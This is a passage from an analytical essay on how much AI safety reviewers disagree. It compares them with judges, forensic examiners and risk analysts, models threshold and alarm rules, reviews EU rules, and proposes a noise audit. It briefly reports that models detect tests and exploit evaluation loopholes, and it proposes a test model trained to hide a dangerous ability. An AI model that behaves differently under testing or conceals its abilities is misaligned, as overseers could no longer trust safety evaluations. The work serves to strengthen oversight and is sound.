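| Sentencing judges | Same file | Years in prison | None on the right sentence | Same law, different aims | Many |
| Court psychologists | Separate interviews | Legal yes-or-no test | Little | Largely | Some |
| Ammonia plant teams | Same documents, separate analyses | Accidents per year | Almost none | Mixed | Few |
| AI reviewers | Often separate tests | Varies by developer | Fast for abilities, almost none for catastrophes | Mixed | Many |

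AI reviewers often gather their evidence separately, as the ammonia plant teams did, and may have very different amounts of time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. US government testers assessed Claude Opus 4.6's hacking abilities in about a week.

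The code's safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, a group the European Commission describes as small. Developers can express a risk as a score, a grid of likelihood and impact, or a probability distribution, or in another adequate format (English text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page). Each developer also defines its own risk tiers, so "moderate" risk may mean different things at different companies. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed audit criteria exist.

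Reviewers get little feedback on their assessments of the most serious risks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Suppose two reviewers disagreed about one of those models and no attack followed. They still would not know who was right, because the safeguards may have worked, nobody may have tried, or the model may never have been much help.

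Their training varies too. The code suggests that evaluators should have a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. A virologist and a software engineer could both qualify and notice different things in the same file. But many reviewers belong to a small field and read the same research, which could make them agree even when they are wrong.

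Values affect safety work as well as the final decision. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that this work involves deciding what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Two reviewers who agree on every result can therefore disagree about whether the testing was sufficient.

No single profession matches AI review on all five features, and the best comparison depends on what the reviewers have to decide.

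| Question | Better guides | Estimated disagreement between two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| How well does the model do on a narrow test? | Joint tests by government institutes; ammonia plant teams' basic facts | 1 to 6 percentage points on an easy test, 5 to 20 on a hard one |
| Has the model crossed a capability threshold? | Fingerprint and firearms examiners, court psychologists, sentencing judges | Opposite verdicts 20 to 45 percent of the time, if the models fall on both sides of the threshold |
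| How likely is a catastrophe? | Chemical and nuclear risk analysts | A typical factor of 5 to 80, for small probabilities |

### A narrow test result

The first range comes mainly from the 2024 joint test of Llama 3.1. On school mathematics, two institutes' scores differed by an average of 4.3 percentage points before they aligned their software and 1.1 points afterwards. On reading comprehension, where they deliberately gave the model different instructions, the average gap was 6.3 points.

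Those gaps might be larger on a hard test, because scores have little room to differ when a model answers 95 percent of questions correctly. The American score of 96.4 percent means odds of about 27 to 1 of a correct answer, and Singapore's first score of 89.9 percent means about 9 to 1. If the same threefold difference in odds arose on a test where the model answers about half the questions correctly, one institute would report 63 percent and the other 37 percent. Converting all the pairs of mathematics scores in this way gives an average gap of 18 points before the institutes aligned their software and 6 points afterwards.

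The conversion assumes that differences in method multiply the odds by the same factor on easy and hard tests, which nobody has checked. The institutes' 2025 hacking tests suggest that the lower end of the range is more realistic for reviewers who share a basic method, because most changes of settings in those tests had little effect. The ammonia plant teams also agreed much more closely about pipes once they had settled the pipes' lengths and hours of use.

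Bengio and colleagues also note that models now distinguish tests from real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations, more often than before. If a model behaves differently whenever it detects a test, every reviewer may record the same misleading result.

### A threshold decision

Imagine that reviewers score models for a dangerous ability from 0 to 100, that the threshold is 60 and that system noise is 10 points. A model's position is the average score it would get from all qualified reviewers. If a reviewer finds the threshold crossed with probability p, two independent reviewers disagree when the first says yes and the second says no, or the reverse:

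chance of disagreement = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

| Model's average score | Distance below the threshold | One reviewer finds it crossed | Two reviewers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | None | 50% | 50% |
| 55 | Half a standard deviation of noise | 31% | 43% |
| 50 | One standard deviation | 16% | 27% |
| 40 | Two standard deviations | 2% | 4% |

Disagreement is the same for models equally far above the threshold. Reviewers will therefore agree about most models while the threshold is far off, and disagree more as newer models approach it. Early agreement is weak evidence that they will still agree when the decision becomes difficult.

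For a whole set of models, the rate depends on how much the models differ compared with the noise. That is what reliability measures, and it equals the correlation between two randomly chosen reviewers' scores. If the models' true differences also follow a bell curve and the threshold is at the median, then:

chance of disagreement = arccos(reliability) / π

Here arccos is the angle, in radians, whose cosine is the reliability. A reliability of 0 gives 50 percent disagreement, the same as tossing coins, and a reliability of 1 gives none.

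| Reliability | Where a similar figure appears | Two reviewers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | Reviews of neuroscience manuscripts | 44% |
| 0.46 | Survey of 208 sentencing judges | 35% |
| 0.60 | Ammonia plant teams' first estimates | 30% |
| 0.80 | A hypothetical, more consistent group | 20% |

Other professions have recorded similar rates. Pairs of court psychologists disagreed in 19 to 31 percent of cases, fingerprint examiners disagreed on about 20 percent of the non-matching pairs in the retest, and firearms examiners disagreed on 45 percent of bullets from different guns. These figures and the calculation suggest a disagreement rate of 20 to 45 percent. The fingerprint rate is probably too optimistic a guide, because the examiners all looked at the same images and answered a question that depends little on values.

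Anthropic's staff surveys fit the range only loosely. Excluding one participant who never answered directly, the first answers about Opus 4.6 split 11 to 4, so two random participants would have disagreed 42 percent of the time. For Mythos Preview, only one of 18 answers about its current ability was "yes", so two random participants would have disagreed only 11 percent of the time.

Overall disagreement also falls if the threshold is high enough that reviewers rarely find it crossed. At a reliability of 0.46, two reviewers who each find it crossed in 16 percent of their judgments disagree only 20 percent of the time. But when one of them finds it crossed, the other disagrees 63 percent of the time. The same pattern held for the Canadian judges who screened refugee appeals. A company that commissions one review of a model near its threshold should therefore expect that, if the reviewer finds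 the threshold crossed, a second reviewer might well disagree.

### What the decision rule does

Adding reviewers can raise or lower the number of alarms, depending on how the organisation combines their verdicts. For a model one standard deviation below the threshold, a single reviewer raises an alarm 16 percent of the time. With three independent reviewers, the chance that at least one does so is:

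1 − 0.841³ = 0.40

| Rule for raising an alarm | Alarm for a model one standard deviation below | No alarm for a model one standard deviation above |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer finds the threshold crossed | 16% | 16% |
| At least one of three does | 40% | 0.4% |
| At least two of three do | 7% | 7% |
| All three do | 0.4% | 40% |
| The average of three scores is above the threshold | 4% | 4% |

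Requiring only one alarm means almost never missing a model that is clearly above the threshold, but it can do more harm than it prevents if most models are below. Suppose 90 models are one standard deviation below the threshold and 10 are one standard deviation above, and that a needless alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed danger does 10. The total harm is about 30 units with a single reviewer, 37 if any one of three can raise the alarm, and 8 if the organisation averages three scores.

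If missing a danger would be so harmful that an organisation will accept a miss rate of at most 0.4 percent, it should still average the scores but lower the threshold. Lowering it by about half a standard deviation of noise, from 60 to 55 in the example, misses as few dangerous models as counting verdicts does. It also raises alarms for only 21 percent of the models one standard deviation below the original threshold, instead of 40 percent. Averaging does better because it reflects how worried each reviewer is, while counting verdicts treats a score of 61 the same as a score of 95.

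Requiring all three reviewers to find the threshold crossed has the same effect as letting a developer consult three reviewers and publish only the most favourable opinion. The developer could present 40 percent of the models one standard deviation above the threshold as below it, even if every reviewer was honest. Brundage and colleagues warn that flexible standards invite this kind of "opinion shopping" and recommend standard contracts to prevent it.

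All of these figures depend on the reviewers being independent, and none of the rules corrects an error that all the reviewers share.

### A probability of catastrophe

The judges and fingerprint examiners are poor guides to disagreement about very small probabilities. Chemical and nuclear risk analysts are better guides, because they too estimate the probability of events that have rarely or never happened. Estimates from any two of the ammonia plant teams typically differed by a factor of 10, or a factor of 5 once the teams had agreed on basic facts.

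An AI catastrophe may require more uncertain steps than a broken pipe. A reviewer might estimate the chance that a model can help someone make a weapon, that someone gets past its safeguards, and that the attempt then kills many people. Suppose estimates of each step vary as much as the ammonia teams' estimates of an accident, with a standard deviation of 0.84 powers of ten after agreeing on the facts and 1.15 before. If a reviewer's deviations on the three steps are unrelated, their product has a standard deviation √3 times as large:

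- with agreed facts: 0.84 × √3 = 1.45 powers of ten, a typical factor of 24 between two reviewers
- without agreed facts: 1.15 × √3 = 1.99 powers of ten, a typical factor of about 80

This gives a factor of 5 to 80, where the low end applies if reviewers disagree no more than engineers with agreed facts about a single accident. The upper end could be too low, because if reviewers who are pessimistic about one step are equally pessimistic about the others, the typical factor is about 250 even with agreed facts. The range also applies only to small probabilities, since if one reviewer puts the chance at 20 percent, another cannot give a figure 80 times higher.

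A developer that accepts a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 a year would get opposite verdicts from reviewers who estimate 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50,000, even if both call the risk "low". Asking reviewers for numbers reveals this disagreement but does not reduce it.

### What European rules and auditing proposals ask for

Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) found that no standards existed for the quality of evaluations of general-purpose AI, although the EU already required some of these evaluations. They proposed internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability as goals. The European code now includes the first three, so results must be sound within the test, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible.

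The code's safety chapter defines reproducibility as the ability to get consistent results from the same data, code, techniques and conditions. Checking for it would have caught the problem with Singapore's mathematics score, because the institutes' software differed, but would not show whether two people would draw the same conclusion from a correct score. The chapter mentions agreement between human annotators only as one example of how a developer might show that its labels are unbiased.

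The code also requires outside evaluators for many models. A developer may go without them if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if the developer searches properly and finds nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty. The section on outside evaluators does not require two of them to judge the same evidence separately and compare their answers.

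A noise audit could still help developers follow the code, which requires a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for uncertainties in the assessment, such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and nobody can tell whether it is large enough without an estimate of the noise. In the earlier example, with a threshold of 60 and noise of 10 points, a developer that relies on one reviewer would have to act at any score above about 44 to catch a model exactly at the threshold 95 percent of the time (60 − 1.64 × 10). If it averaged three independent scores, it would have to act only when the average was above about 50.

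Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models and run its own evaluations. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) explains how the Commission appoints independent experts for these evaluations. The articles on experts cover selection, confidentiality, and financial and contractual ties to developers, but do not require anyone to check whether the experts would agree with each other.

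The Commission's AI Office also plans to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Such scores could exclude unqualified or compromised evaluators. But in the 1974 sentencing experiment, experienced judges disagreed about as much as newer ones, so credentials are weak evidence of consistency.

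Brundage and colleagues want independent watchdogs to track whether auditors "come to similar conclusions given the same evidence", and suggest that an oversight body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with equivalent access. They think other auditors who read a full audit report and have the same access should generally be able to reach similar conclusions.

A repeated audit is a duplicate assessment, so one repeat would measure the total disagreement but not its components. The second auditor should start without seeing the first auditor's report.

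Martino Lena proposes a public classification of the choices behind developers' safety claims, without telling developers which choices to make. This could help separate noise from policy. Two reviewers who apply the same rule but stop testing at different times are producing noise. If one developer stops after a week and another after a month because their published rules differ, a regulator can debate the rules.

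### A noise audit for AI reviewers

A useful audit could have 20 reviewers and 12 evidence files, each describing one model's test results, safeguards and sample behaviour. Every reviewer would judge every file, which statisticians call a fully crossed design. With 20 reviewers, the estimate of level noise would have a standard error of about 16 percent of its value (1 / √(2 × 19)), compared with 50 percent for three reviewers.

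The files should not name the model or its developer, because reviewers might trust one company more than another. Reviewers might still recognise published scores, so some files should describe unreleased versions or contain altered figures. About half of the models should be close to the threshold, where disagreement matters most, and the rest clearly above or below it. The auditor should report disagreement in points as well as reliability, because the mix of files affects reliability.

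For each file, reviewers would privately record:

- a score from 0 to 100, and whether the model has crossed the threshold
- the probability of a defined catastrophe within a year, as any figure they like
- the highest probability they would accept
- the evidence that mattered most, and what would change their verdict

The second and third answers separate a prediction from a value judgment. Assessors' reasons matter even when their verdicts match, as METR's and Anthropic's did on Opus 4.6.

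Each reviewer would assess four of the files again about a month later, with new code names and the contents in a different order, to measure occasion noise. The fingerprint researchers waited seven months, but AI changes so fast that reviewers might by then have good reasons to judge the same evidence differently. Each reviewer would read 16 files in total, which would take eight working days at half a day per file. That is less than half the period the European code suggests for one evaluation.

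An audit that gives reviewers identical files can't measure how much more they would disagree if they collected their own evidence. In a second arm of the audit, six teams would test the same two models separately, with equal access and 20 business days each. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points when reviewers read identical files and 15 when teams run their own tests on the same models, separate testing adds about 11 points of noise (√(15² − 10²)). Six teams would give only a rough estimate. The auditor could then send each team's results to several reviewers from the first arm, to see whether differences in the results lead to different verdicts.

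The auditor should publish the questions and planned analysis in advance. Otherwise, an auditor who finds wide disagreement on one measure and little on another, as in Anthropic's productivity survey, could publish only the result that looks better. After its 2024 joint test, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes discussed registering experiments in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results.

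One of the two models in the second arm should have a dangerous ability that its developer has trained it to hide. The teams would know that one of the models might be hiding an ability, but not which one. At least one question would then have a known answer, as in the fingerprint tests. If all six teams missed the ability, their agreement would be evidence of a shared blind spot.
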